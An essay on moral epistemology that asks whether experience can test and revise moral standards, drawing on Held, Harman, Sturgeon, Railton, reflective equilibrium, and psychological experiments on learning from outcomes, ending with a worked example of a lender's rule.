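All three versions of the view allow for a great deal of learning. Cohen distinguished fundamental principles from rules of regulation, which people adopt because of the effects they expect. Tax codes, school rules and the manager's policy on staff votes are all rules of regulation, and experience could give people good reason to replace all of them. Cohen also thought that people are often unaware of their own fundamental principles and may be surprised to discover them. So the manager could learn from the collapse that she had cared about her staff's health all along, and sincerely describe this discovery as a change in her standard.

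It is harder to say what the manager learns when she decides how much health matters compared with freedom. Mandle suggests that Cohen's argument applies here too, so that if one value outweighs another in a particular case, some more general principle must explain why. She would then have been committed to an answer before the conflict arose. But she may never have considered such a conflict, and there may be no fact about what she would have said if asked. In that case, the claim that she merely applied a principle she already held is no better supported than the claim that she learned a new one.

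The view's implications are clearest for a manager whose ultimate standard was deference to her staff. The collapse alone gives her no reason to change her mind. Hume would say she might come to care about their health, and Kant would say she could see her mistake by thinking about what reason requires. Cohen would say she could compare her principle with her judgments about cases, including imaginary ones, but if she judged every case by whether her staff had decided for themselves, she would find nothing to correct.

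## How a standard can be tested without assuming it

Suppose a manager wants to test the standard that her staff should decide for themselves, and she judges every case by whether they did. An outcome counts against the standard only if she judges it bad, but an act that met the standard beforehand will still meet it afterwards, so the standard can never fail. If she judges by another standard, she assumes that the other one is right, and someone who trusts the first could just as well conclude that the second has failed. The American philosopher Virginia Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, describes this as the point at which critics of moral testing believe they have won.

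The argument has gaps, however. What meets a standard can depend on facts that nobody knew beforehand, so applying it can later give a different result. A person may also already accept both standards, in which case she assumes nothing new by using one to test the other. And she may judge that something is bad without relying on any standard she could state.

### Failing by its own measure

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of a roof that collapses under heavy snow. Someone explains that for a house with that much snow, the rafters ought to have been at least two inches by eight, not two by six. This "ought" is uncontroversial because everyone wants roofs to stay up. The collapse shows the builder that his rule for rafters was too lax, and nobody needs a new idea of what roofs are for.

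A moral standard based on results can fail in the same way. Suppose a head teacher thinks discipline is good to the extent that it makes children considerate, and he punishes every unkind word. By summer, the children are reporting each other's remarks to get their enemies into trouble. He doesn't need anyone else's view of education to see that his rule has failed. Even the manager's deference to her staff might fail this way if a month of double shifts left them too tired to decide anything for themselves.

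But the head teacher has learned only that a secondary principle was wrong. He still judges discipline by whether it makes children considerate, and his experience gave him no evidence about whether he should. If he had wanted to make children afraid of him, he could have improved his methods in the same way.

### Clashing with another standard

Harman asks in *Ethics and observation* whether one teacher is better or worse than another if she teaches her students more but makes them unhappy. A head teacher could value both learning and happiness for years without having to answer, because his best teachers happened to have cheerful classes. If he then hires a brilliant but harsh teacher, he has to change at least one of these standards. He already accepted both, so he has not assumed his conclusion.

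Harman suggests settling the conflict by requiring that students learn a certain minimum and, beyond that, that their teachers not make them miserable. Another head teacher could put happiness first and ask for as much learning as it allows. The conflict shows that something has to give way in cases like this one, but not what. It also arises only if the person has standards that can conflict. A head teacher who thought children were there to be drilled and caring about their happiness was weakness would hire the harsh teacher and notice no problem. Dewey's three sources of moral evidence make conflict more likely, because other people's claims and disapproval count along with one's own wants.

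### Reactions that no stated standard predicts

People's own reactions sometimes surprise them. Held describes someone who expects to approve when a wrongdoer gets the punishment he deserves, but who finds when he sees it happen that he is less of a retributivist than he thought. Someone else believes that helping people is less of an obligation than not harming them, and her own dismay surprises her when she sees people starve because others would not help.

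Held thinks that such experiences can test a moral theory much as observations test a scientific one. A moral theory "predicts" by prescribing what a particular person should do in particular circumstances. For example, "do not torture human beings" implies that a guard should not torture this person in this prison. The person then acts, or watches others act, and finds out whether she can accept what the theory prescribes. If she refuses to follow it and judges that she was right to refuse, she has evidence against it. She must make sure that her refusal was deliberate, since a pacifist who hits a burglar in a panic has not refuted pacifism. Held also allows her to set aside reactions that she traces to nausea, drink, popular opinion or an old distaste.

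A critic will say that anyone who judges that she was right to refuse must be relying on some other theory, even if she can't state it. Held accepts that this may be true, but answers that scientific observation also depends on theory. Harman agrees with her about observation, since even seeing that children are setting fire to a cat takes some knowledge of animals, gasoline and burning.

This dependence is circular only if the observation depends on the theory it is used to test. Reading a mercury thermometer relies on a theory of how mercury expands, so a thermometer would be a poor way to test that theory, but it is a good way to test a forecast of frost. The retributivist's dismay similarly depends on much that he has learned about people and suffering, but not on retributivism, which would have led him to expect satisfaction. So the circularity argument does not rule out his dismay as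 evidence.

Reactions like his could correct more than the other two kinds of failure can, because they can count against an ultimate standard even when all of a person's stated standards agree with it. They are also easy to misread. A medical student who faints at the first incision has a strong reaction that none of her standards predicted, but she would be foolish to conclude from it that surgery is wrong.

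### Harman and Sturgeon on moral observation

Harman would accept that the retributivist's dismay is independent of his theory but still doubt that it is evidence, because his upbringing might explain it completely. He makes the doubt more exact by distinguishing two meanings of "observation". When someone sees the burning cat and thinks "that's wrong", her observation may be what she thinks, that the act is wrong, or the event of her thinking it. The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong could explain why the act is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why she had the thought. In the proton example, an unbroken chain of explanation runs from the theory to the physicist's thought. Harman finds a break in this chain in ethics, because the wrongness of an act does not seem to affect anything that reaches the observer's eyes.

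He considers the possibility that the children burned the cat because doing so was wrong, in which case the wrongness caused what she saw. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain their behaviour, whether or not the belief was true.

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied in his essay "Moral Explanations" that moral facts do appear in good explanations. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his test. If a fact is completely irrelevant to an event, the event would have happened without that fact, and we could have explained the event just as well. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and asks whether they are relevant in this sense. Hitler would not have ordered mass exterminations if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity is relevant to explaining why he did. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) applies the test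 to the cat. The children would have had to do something else, such as brushing the cat, for their act not to have been wrong, and then the observer would not have thought it wrong.

One objection is that ordinary facts already explain moral beliefs, so moral facts add nothing. In an example from lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare, Alice keeps her word and Charles comes to believe that she is good. If her goodness consists in keeping her word, it passes Sturgeon's test, since Charles would not have formed the belief without it. A critic says that her keeping her word is enough to explain his belief. But Railton points out that chemists still explain reactions by valence (the capacity of atoms to form bonds), although physicists can describe the same facts in terms of atomic structure. Similarly, if Alice's goodness is made up of facts like her keeping her word, the two explanations of Charles's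 belief can both be true.

A more serious problem is that the test is too easy to pass. A slaveholder who sees a man escaping might think the escape is wrong. In his view, leaving would not have been wrong if the man had been free, and then he would not have thought it wrong. So by his standards, the wrongness of the escape explains his judgment as well as the wrongness of burning the cat explains ours. Sturgeon has shown that people who are already confident in a moral outlook can use it to explain what they observe. That is a fair reply to someone who claims that moral facts could never explain anything, but it does not help a person who wonders whether her outlook is the right one. *Moral explanation* (Majors 2007), a survey of the debate, also discusses the test's limitations, but argues that some explanations require moral properties.

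### Railton's feedback

Harman allowed that moral facts might be made up of ordinary facts that do explain observations, just as a watch's goodness may consist partly in its keeping time. Railton tries to develop this idea by looking for facts that hold whatever we think about them and that also affect what we perceive, want and do.

Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels wretched and craves milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk will make him worse. Railton defines what is good for Lonnie as what a fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want in his situation, which here is plenty of clear fluid. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels terrible. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys two bottles because the brand is familiar, and cheers up within hours. After several trips like this, he wants clear drinks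 rather than milk when he is ill abroad, though he may never find out why.

Lonnie does not need a standard for drinks to get this result, because whether his body recovers does not depend on what he believes. He would have felt worse after the milk even if he had been convinced it was good for him. So a fact about what is good for him has changed what he wants, which is the sort of connection Harman could not find. The case also somewhat supports the idea that pleasure is evidence, since creatures whose feelings never matched their needs would not have survived for long. Railton does not claim much for this argument. He says people can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests, and a culture can teach them to want what is bad for them. He also does not need to deny instrumentalism, which he broadly accepts, because Lonnie wanted to feel better all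 along.

Railton then extends the account to morality. He takes an arrangement to be right so far as a fully informed person would approve of it while counting the interests of everyone affected equally. If an arrangement discounts some group's interests, people in that group are likely to become dissatisfied, and this can happen while everyone still believes the arrangement is just. Suppose the night cleaners at the manager's firm have no vote on working hours, and nobody, including the cleaners, thinks this unfair. They may still lose interest in the work and leave after a few months. If they later call the rule unfair, it is partly because the rule neglected their interests. When such groups can organise, they press for norms that take more account of them. Railton mentions rebellions against feudal estates and movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. He thinks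 history can therefore provide "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve everyone's interests.

But people also protest when they lose unfair advantages. Railton notes that much unrest begins when someone threatens a group's customary entitlements, and slaveholders have fought to keep theirs. An observer who wants to decide which unrest is a sign of injustice must already hold that everyone's interests count equally. Railton gets that principle from what he thinks distinguishes moral judgment from other kinds, not from the unrest. So history may show people which arrangements satisfy his criterion, but it can't show someone who rejects the criterion that she is mistaken. Railton accepts something close to this. Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it is safe, can admit that he is unjust and ask why that should matter to him.

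The strength of the signal also depends on how much power a group has. Railton points out that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years, and that children and future generations can't organise at all. He expects at most an uneven long-term trend towards including groups that can organise.

We also have to test his criterion against particular cases. Under it, people should add up everyone's interests and do what satisfies them best, so it might well require the doctor to cut up one healthy patient to save five. If it does, we have to decide whether to give up the criterion or our judgment about the doctor.

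### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers make such decisions by reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the basic procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of inference. People amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

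The process starts from a person's judgments about cases. According to *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston, 2010), she discards the judgments she has reason to distrust, and those that remain are her considered judgments, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points". She looks for principles that fit them, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of. She may even revise a judgment that fits perfectly, because she may no longer like it once she sees the principle behind it.

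The manager could start with the principle that she should overrule her staff only to protect someone's health. That implies she should have let them scrap the training scheme, and she is sure she was right to keep it. So she tries a broader principle, that she should overrule them whenever a vote would badly damage their prospects. But then she would have to stop a colleague from leaving for a riskier job, which seems absurd. She limits the principle to decisions about how the firm runs. This implies she should cancel the staff's beloved but useless Friday meeting if it is holding back their careers. She dislikes that result, but on reflection she accepts it.

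Norman Daniels distinguished this narrow version of the method from a wide one, which also uses background theories, such as theories of what persons are like or what morality is for. Brophy (2009), in *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, prefers the wide version because these theories give people more grounds for changing their minds. Research on tiredness, for instance, might persuade the manager that a vote taken at the end of a long shift shows little about what her staff want.

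Critics object that the process is circular because it supports moral judgments with other moral judgments. In *Moral Epistemology*, Nagel grants that the reasoning is moral at every point, but says "the partial independence of the points creates a kind of check". The manager formed her view of the training scheme before she thought of her principle about health, so the two could conflict, and they did.

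What should count as a disagreement is less clear. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right, and most people are sure that it would be wrong. Eggleston argues that this need not count against utilitarianism if, by utilitarian standards, it is good for people to have that conviction. A utilitarian might think that judges who recoil from framing anybody do far more good over a career than judges who consider it case by case. Under Eggleston's proposal, fewer conflicts with people's judgments count against a theory, but its defenders still have to show that having those judgments does good.

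### What living through a case adds

Rawls's method allows imagined cases, such as the doctor with five dying patients. Harman compares such cases to thought experiments in physics, in which physicists check a hypothesis against the sense of what should happen that they have acquired by working with current theory. Held thinks thought experiments are not enough, because they show only whether the parts of a person's moral outlook agree with one another. She thinks a theory must also be tested in actual choices and by the experience of living with their results.

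She overstates the difference, since an imagined case can surprise people too. Most people who accept that it is better to save five than one do not expect the case of the healthy patient whose organs could save five others. But someone who imagines a case chooses what to put in it. The retributivist may have pictured a defiant criminal and a just sentence, and left out the man's shaking hands and his mother in the corridor. He may also have been wrong about how he would react. Living through the case corrects both mistakes, and if he has to pass the sentence himself, he will keep finding out for years whether he can stand by it.

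Lived cases can also mislead because they are so vivid. The retributivist sees the man he is punishing but may never have met the victim. Before he gives up his theory, he should find out whether he would still feel dismayed after spending an afternoon with the victim's family. If he would, his dismay is better evidence than his original reaction was. If he wouldn't, he has a conflict to think through that no imagined case had shown him.

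### Coherence from bad starting points

A person who begins with bad judgments and principles can adjust them to each other until they fit perfectly. A slaveholder, for example, might conclude that he had been inconsistent in letting some slaves learn to read, and put a stop to it. Eggleston reports T. M. Scanlon's distinction between using this method, called reflective equilibrium, to describe the morality someone already holds and using it to decide what to believe. The result may be an entirely accurate description of the slaveholder's morality, but it gives the rest of us no reason to believe that he is right.

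Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare and J. J. C. Smart, conclude that a moral theory need not match people's intuitions. But the theory then needs support from somewhere else. Nagel calls intuitions the only data we have for testing general moral claims, and adds that when people explain one away as a prejudice, they generally rely on other intuitions.

Brophy's answer is to filter intuitions by their causes before using them. He examines disgust, bias towards relatives and people who look like oneself, and the urge to retaliate, and argues that people should trust an intuition less if its source tends to produce errors. Some of this filtering can be neutral. If a magistrate finds that she passes harsher sentences when she has a headache, both lenient and severe colleagues can agree that she should correct for the headache's effect. Correcting factual errors can help in a similar way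 if the slaveholder's judgments depend on a false belief about what enslaved people can feel or learn.

But we can call bias towards relatives a source of error only if we already think relatives do not deserve the extra concern, and many people think they do. Brophy himself treats strong emotion sometimes as a reason to trust an intuition less and sometimes as a reason to trust it more, and telling which requires some moral judgment. A slaveholder would pass every neutral filter if he had no false beliefs about the people he owned and his feelings were as calm and consistent as his principles. Experience might still change him, as Held hopes, but only if he reacted to it in a way that his principles did not predict.

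### Where the comparison with science fails

Scientists also start from beliefs they have not proved, and sometimes they reject an observation instead of a theory. Held adds that people exaggerate the difference between moral and scientific disagreement. They compare a simple observation, such as litmus paper turning blue, with a hard moral question, such as whether a particular woman should have an abortion. They would find hardly any disagreement about whether it is better, other things being equal, for a man to be free of severe pain. They also count everyone's moral opinions as evidence of disagreement, but nobody thinks second-year students refute the laws of mechanics when their lab results come out wrong.

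The comparison fails mainly because scientists can check their instruments in ways that people can't check their moral reactions. If two physicists disagree about what a cloud chamber shows, they can use another kind of detector and explain why it works without assuming either physicist's conclusion. When the retributivist wonders whether to trust his dismay, he can consult his other reactions and other people's, but he has no separate account of how any of them detects wrongness. A comparison with mathematics fails too. Harman points out that although numbers can't be seen, physicists need mathematics to explain what they do see, which gives it indirect support. He finds no observation whose explanation needs a basic moral principle.

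Held says that in perception people should let the world impose its truth on them, whereas in moral experience they should actively choose what to approve and impose their choices on the world. This raises another problem for her account of moral observation, since an observation is a good test largely because the observer can't choose the result. If the retributivist could decide whether to approve of the punishment, he would learn nothing new from his decision. Held's examples are more convincing than her description of them, because the people in them did not choose to be dismayed.

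Nagel also notes that scientists try to reach shared beliefs about how things are, whereas people seeking moral agreement try to reach shared standards of conduct, which he thinks requires them to change their motives. If he is right, agreement is weaker evidence in ethics than in science. A firm could end a dispute about double shifts by hiring only people who do not mind working them. Everyone there would agree, but nobody would have learned whether the shifts were wrong.

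## Experiments on whether people revise moral standards after seeing outcomes

Held and Railton both assume that people's standards can change when they see the results of acting on them. Psychologists have begun to test this by giving people moral choices, showing them the results and recording what they choose next. But a person who chooses differently after a bad result may have revised her beliefs about what meets her standard, changed the standard's scope or weight, or changed the ultimate standard itself, and researchers cannot tell which from her choices alone.

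### How a moral habit forms

Much of this work borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine or an animal can use rewards to learn which actions to repeat. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) applied it to morality in *Action, Outcome, and Value*. In the simplest version, the learner stores a value for each action. After each attempt, it compares the reward with the stored value and moves the value part of the way towards the reward:

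new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose a girl is neither inclined nor disinclined to own up when she breaks something, so owning up has a value of 0. Each time she owns up, her father is kind, which counts as a reward of 1, and her learning rate is 0.2. After the first time, the value is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After the second it is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36, and after the third it is 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.488. The increases get smaller because her father's kindness surprises her less each time.

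The formula records how well owning up has turned out but not why. Cushman illustrates this with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat will still press the lever just after eating until it lost interest in food. Animals and people also have a second system, which predicts the outcome of each action and chooses by how much they want that outcome. A rat using this system would not press the lever. Cushman suggests that the first system underlies the sense that some acts are wrong in themselves, and the second underlies judgments about consequences. In one experiment he cites, people's blood vessels constricted when they fired a fake gun at someone, though they knew it was harmless. In another, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn harmful acts in imaginary dilemmas, even when the two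 tests were two years apart.

In Cushman's account, a learner comes to treat an action that has often led to rewards as if it were rewarding in itself. This could explain how habits of the kind Dewey described outlast their purpose, and how a secondary principle might come to feel like an ultimate standard. The girl might grow up thinking honesty needs no further justification, even though she first became honest because it pleased her father.

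But the formula cannot correct the reward. If the girl's father had mocked her for owning up, the reward would have been −1, the same three steps would have brought the value to −0.488, and she would have learned just as quickly to keep quiet. Cushman describes reward as a subjective mapping from events to pleasant or unpleasant states. A learner of this kind can revise a working rule by finding out which acts bring what she likes, but she cannot revise an ultimate standard this way, because she cannot find out whether she is right to like it.

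Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, is more optimistic about what learning from error can achieve. He argues that people build models of their social world, including what it is like to be somebody else, and keep adjusting them when their expectations fail, which can lead them to moral ideas their community does not share. He also points out that "learning" is a success term, so a child who picks up lying because it is rewarded has not learned anything about morality. To define success, Railton lists features that he thinks rival moral theories share, such as impartiality, consistency and a concern with who is harmed or helped. He takes these features, like his earlier criterion of counting everyone's interests equally, from existing moral thought rather than from experience.

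Ayars (2016) raised a more basic problem for Cushman's account. People learn to dislike many actions without thinking them immoral, so moral judgment must involve more than learned aversion. She also saw little evidence for one of the account's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward make different moral judgments.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people different experiences of outcomes and tested whether they then made different decisions. Each participant read 13 dilemmas adapted from a set based on historical events. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. By cost–benefit reasoning, they meant a fairly crude comparison of how many people the most obvious outcomes would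 affect and how likely those outcomes were.

In one dilemma, it is 1987 and you are halfway up a rope ladder on a sinking ferry. A man below you has frozen and is blocking everyone behind him. If you push him off, he will probably die, but the others can climb out. After choosing, participants read what happened, rated the outcome from −100 (extremely bad) to 100 (extremely good), and went on to the next dilemma.

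The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the first, cost–benefit reasoning always led to the better outcome. If you pushed the man, the remaining passengers escaped, and if you didn't, they all drowned. In the second, following the rule always led to the better outcome. If you pushed the man, his foot caught the ladder and brought it down with him, so nobody else could get out. If you left him alone, he soon lost his footing and fell, and everyone behind him escaped.

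In eight dilemmas, acting meant doing what cost–benefit reasoning favoured, such as pushing the man. In the other five, it meant doing what a rule favoured, such as quitting a job in a laboratory that experiments on animals. Participants therefore could not succeed every time by always acting or always holding back.

In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 per cent in the first dilemma to 68 per cent in the last in the group where it worked, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the group where it failed. Three further experiments found similar changes.

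The researchers also tested whether the effect carried over to other questions. One questionnaire measured how far participants accepted harming some people to help more, and another measured how far they thought people should follow moral rules. In the later experiments, participants also divided £200 between two charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen decision. In one pair, one charity promotes human challenge trials, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development, and the other funds conventional medical research. The table gives the gaps between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

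| Experiment | Participants | Gap in accepting sacrificial harm | Gap in support for rules | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | 0.56 | not measured | not measured |
| 2 | 380 | 0.42 | 0.17 | £97.70 against £86.73 for challenge trials |
| 3 | 834 | 0.52 | 0.20 | no significant difference overall |
| 4 | 727 | tested only for some participants | tested only for some participants | tested only for some participants |

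The effect on attitudes to sacrificial harm is fairly strong, but the effect on donations is weak. The £11 difference in the second experiment was only just statistically significant, and the third experiment, with more than twice as many participants, showed no clear difference across the full sample.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. So in the fourth experiment, the researchers presented the dilemmas and the follow-up questions as two unrelated studies from different universities, on average about two hours apart. The effects still appeared, which makes it unlikely that they were just due to participants trying to please the researchers. However, the researchers tested for these effects only in participants whose choices suggested that they had learned about rules or cost–benefit reasoning in general. One group had about twice as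 many of these participants as the other, so the people compared may have differed from the start. The questionnaire results from the first three experiments avoid this problem because they compare everyone in the two randomly assigned groups.

### What the participants had learned

Maier and colleagues asked whether participants were learning about particular acts or about ways of deciding. One of their models applied Cushman's formula to the two ways of deciding, using the participant's own rating of each outcome, divided by 100, as the reward. If someone began with a value of 0 for cost–benefit reasoning, had a learning rate of 0.2 and rated a rescue at 80, that value would rise to 0.16.

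Another model, in which participants estimate how often each way of deciding turns out well, fitted more people. Suppose a participant begins as if she had already seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed twice and fail twice, so she expects it to work half the time. After three more successes, the total is five out of seven, and she expects it to work about 71 per cent of the time. Most people in the group where cost–benefit reasoning worked seem to have learned something like this. In the other group, most seem to have learned whether to act or hold back. This was reasonable, since holding back was the successful choice in eight of their 13 dilemmas. The researchers suggest that learning to trust rules was harder because there are many different rules, and each dilemma involved different ones.

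Participants also changed their predictions. In the second experiment, the researchers presented new dilemmas and asked how likely each option was to turn out well. The group that had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed rated the actions such reasoning favoured as more likely to turn out well than doing nothing, while the other group rated them as less likely. This change in beliefs about what works could explain the changed choices even if everyone kept the same standard for judging outcomes.

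People whose questionnaire answers become more accepting of harm to a few for the sake of many may now give less weight to the rule against harming, or they may just have become more optimistic about what breaking it achieves. Maier and colleagues lean towards the second kind of explanation, and argue that such questionnaires measure which way of deciding people rely on, not which ethical theory they hold. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (2026) offers more direct questions about how people reached a decision, but it reuses the data from the second experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

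Participants' judgments of right and wrong changed less than their choices. Before each choice, they rated how morally right the action would be. In the first experiment, these ratings moved in the expected direction, though the change was clearer in the group where cost–benefit reasoning worked. In the second, the ratings did not change significantly in either group. The researchers found an overall effect only when they combined the studies. They suggest that some people rated the act itself, regardless of its consequences. If so, a participant could have learned to expect good results from pushing the man, and decided to push him, while still thinking it wrong.

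These findings don't show that people revise their ultimate standards, because the participants judged the outcomes by standards they already held. Everyone could agree that it was bad for a boat's passengers to drown, and the researchers adjusted the stories after a pilot study to make the good and bad outcomes clearer. They suggest that "everyone might be a consequentialist learner", because their models classified at most about 5 per cent of participants as not learning from outcomes. But a person can care about results without thinking that only results matter. Someone who thinks that promises bind her may still pay attention to what happens when she keeps them, and use that to decide which promises to make.

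The experiments are also poor evidence that the participants corrected a mistake. The two groups started with similar standards and moved in opposite directions, so at most one of them can have moved closer to the truth about when to break a rule in real life. The researchers caused these shifts by deciding whether a fictional man's foot would catch on a ladder. Yet 67 per cent of the participants asked said that the task was informative about the real world, and some seem to have let it influence where real money went. Maier and colleagues compare this to learning from novels and films, where characters who break rules prosper in some stories and suffer in others. Such stories may well change a person's standards, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how well the author understands the world.

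Even true outcomes can mislead if there are only a few. Getting home early after running a red light does not show that red lights are unimportant. The manager would need to see many plans like the double shifts, including some that ended well, to tell a bad rule from bad luck. In these experiments, each way of deciding always succeeded or always failed, which made the lesson unusually easy to learn. The researchers say preliminary results from a version with a 70 per cent success rate suggest that people also learn from less consistent feedback. They do not yet know whether the effects last longer than a few hours.

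The experiments provide some of the evidence Ayars found lacking, since people with different histories made different decisions. But they do not support the kind of habit Cushman described, because the two groups found it about equally unpleasant to imagine pointing an unloaded prop gun at another actor's face and pulling the trigger. Half an hour of reading may be too little to change a feeling people have had since childhood, or the participants may have mainly been learning facts about a made-up world.

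Lieder, one of the three researchers, has since studied which consequences people notice. According to the abstract of his talk in UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), people who attend to how their past actions affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more consideration, while people who attend mainly to the effects on their own group become more tribal. When researchers guided participants through structured reflection on the most important consequences of a past decision, this bias weakened and participants became more willing to help strangers in need. The abstract is too short to judge the experiments by, but it describes a revision of both scope and weight, meaning whose interests count and how much. It also suggests that experience alone may not be enough to improve people. If two people can draw opposite lessons from the same decision because they notice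 its effects on different people, they need something besides the outcomes to direct their attention, such as the guided reflection Lieder's participants received.

### Inferring a rule from examples

People learn most moral rules without suffering the consequences of breaking them. A child hears that hitting is wrong, sees her brother sent to his room, and works out what else the rule forbids. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* how she could do this using the statistical "size principle", which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples.

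Suppose a new employee at the manager's firm is trying to work out which of two rules applies in the office kitchen. The first forbids making a mess, which includes four kinds of act, such as spilling coffee and leaving out dirty plates. The second also forbids leaving someone else's mess, which adds four more, such as walking past a spill. In her first month she sees three people told off, all for messes they made themselves.

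If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, each example she saw has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule, and the three together have a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Under the wide rule, the three together have a probability of 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/512. Her examples are therefore 8 times as likely under the narrow rule. The wide rule also forbids everything she saw, but if it were in force, she would probably have seen someone told off for ignoring a spill by now. If she at first thought the wide rule was twice as likely as the narrow one, she should now think the narrow rule is four times as likely as the wide one.

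Many moral rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Some theorists think people are born with a disposition to draw this distinction, and others think it comes from emotion. Nichols and colleagues show that a learner could learn the distinction by reasoning sensibly from the examples she is given.

The size principle does not fully explain why people infer narrow rules. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants in the earlier work needed only one example of a violation to conclude that a rule applied to causing an outcome but not to allowing it. In the kitchen case, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be narrow because they have noticed that most of the rules they have learned are. An innate bias could produce the same result.

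The employee has worked out the scope of a rule, but she has not revised a standard she already held, and she has seen no evidence about whether the rule is a good one. She could infer the rules of a cruel institution in the same way. A child who only ever sees people punished for hurting members of her own group will infer, by the same reasoning, a rule that protects nobody else. This kind of learning from instruction can be entirely rational and still pass on the instructors' mistakes.

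*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants learned unfamiliar moral rules by making choices and receiving corrective feedback. They learned the rules within 30 trials and kept applying them after the feedback stopped. The study has the same limitation, because the feedback came from the researchers. Participants who changed their answers were learning what the researchers counted as correct, not how anyone had fared. They still judged the rules by a standard they already had, which the experiment did not change. They adopted a new rule when it led to choices that did more good overall, and tended to drop it when it conflicted with doing so.

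### Imagined and real choices

Only the donations in Maier and colleagues' dilemmas were real. Held would doubt that imaginary cases like these are a good enough test. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared imagined and real choices directly in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*.

In one experiment, 192 students came one at a time into a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The students did not know that the machine would deliver no shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. They were twice as likely to leave the button alone and let the five mice be shocked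 as the students in the laboratory.

A week or two earlier, the students in the laboratory had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas in which someone could harm one person to save several. How strongly they approved of this did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button, but it did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

Other researchers soon questioned what this showed. Evans and Brandt pointed out that answers to the imaginary dilemmas had predicted the imagined choice about the mice but not the real one, yet the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Arne Roets accepted this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). They said that the study had too few participants to settle the point, and called it important but "far from conclusive". In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life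 Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that they had already made such comparisons. Bostyn and Roets answered that the earlier studies involved taking away a benefit, such as charitable meals for children on another continent, whereas their own students faced the animals they might hurt.

The two groups of students differed in other ways besides whether the mice were real. The students in the laboratory had 20 seconds to decide, with an experimenter in the room, and some of them may have pressed the button just because it was there. They might also have suspected a trick, although the results did not change when the researchers left out the most sceptical students.

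Nobody in this study revised a standard after seeing an outcome. Different students made the imagined and the real choices, and the experiment ended before any mouse could suffer. The study suggests that people may give a rule more weight when imagining a case than when facing it, which gives Held's view some support.

But a real choice is not always a better guide to what someone should do than an imagined one. Bostyn and colleagues mention a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to hurt somebody for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imagined. Most of us would say those people judged better when they were imagining the choice, and gave in to temptation when it was real.

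## Errors that experience does not reveal

Psychologists who study moral learning can control which results their participants see. Outside the laboratory, people partly control this themselves, because they try what they consider acceptable and avoid what they consider wrong. They therefore tend to discover when their standard allows something bad (a false positive), but not when it forbids something good (a false negative).

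### A hundred loans

Suppose a woman runs a small fund that lends money to people in her town. She thinks help should go to people who have proved reliable, so she lends only to applicants who have held the same job for a year. One hundred people apply. A loan would leave fifty of them better off and the other fifty worse off. She and the applicants would agree about which loans had turned out well, so judging results is not a problem in this example.

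Her standard accepts 40 good loans and 15 bad ones, and rejects 10 good loans and 35 bad ones. Of the 55 loans she makes, 73 per cent succeed. She learns about the 15 failures when the borrowers fall behind, but she doesn't learn about the 10 good loans she rejected, because those applicants look to her just like the 35 she was right to turn away.

The failures trouble her, so she starts requiring applicants to have spent two years in the same job. If the next hundred applicants are like the last hundred, she refuses 10 of the bad loans she would have made and 8 of the good ones.

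| | One-year rule | Two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans made | 40 | 32 |
| Bad loans made | 15 | 5 |
| Good loans refused | 10 | 18 |
| Bad loans refused | 35 | 45 |
| Success rate she observes | 73% | 86% |

She will probably think she has learned from her mistakes, and she may be right. Her total errors, counting both kinds, have fallen from 25 to 23. If a bad loan does as much harm as a good loan does good, the new rule is slightly better, since good loans now outnumber bad ones by 27 instead of 25. But if a good loan does twice as much good as a bad one does harm, the net good falls from 65 (twice 40, minus 15) to 59 (twice 32, minus 5), so the new rule is worse. Her success rate rises by the same amount in both cases, so she can't use it to tell whether the new rule is better.

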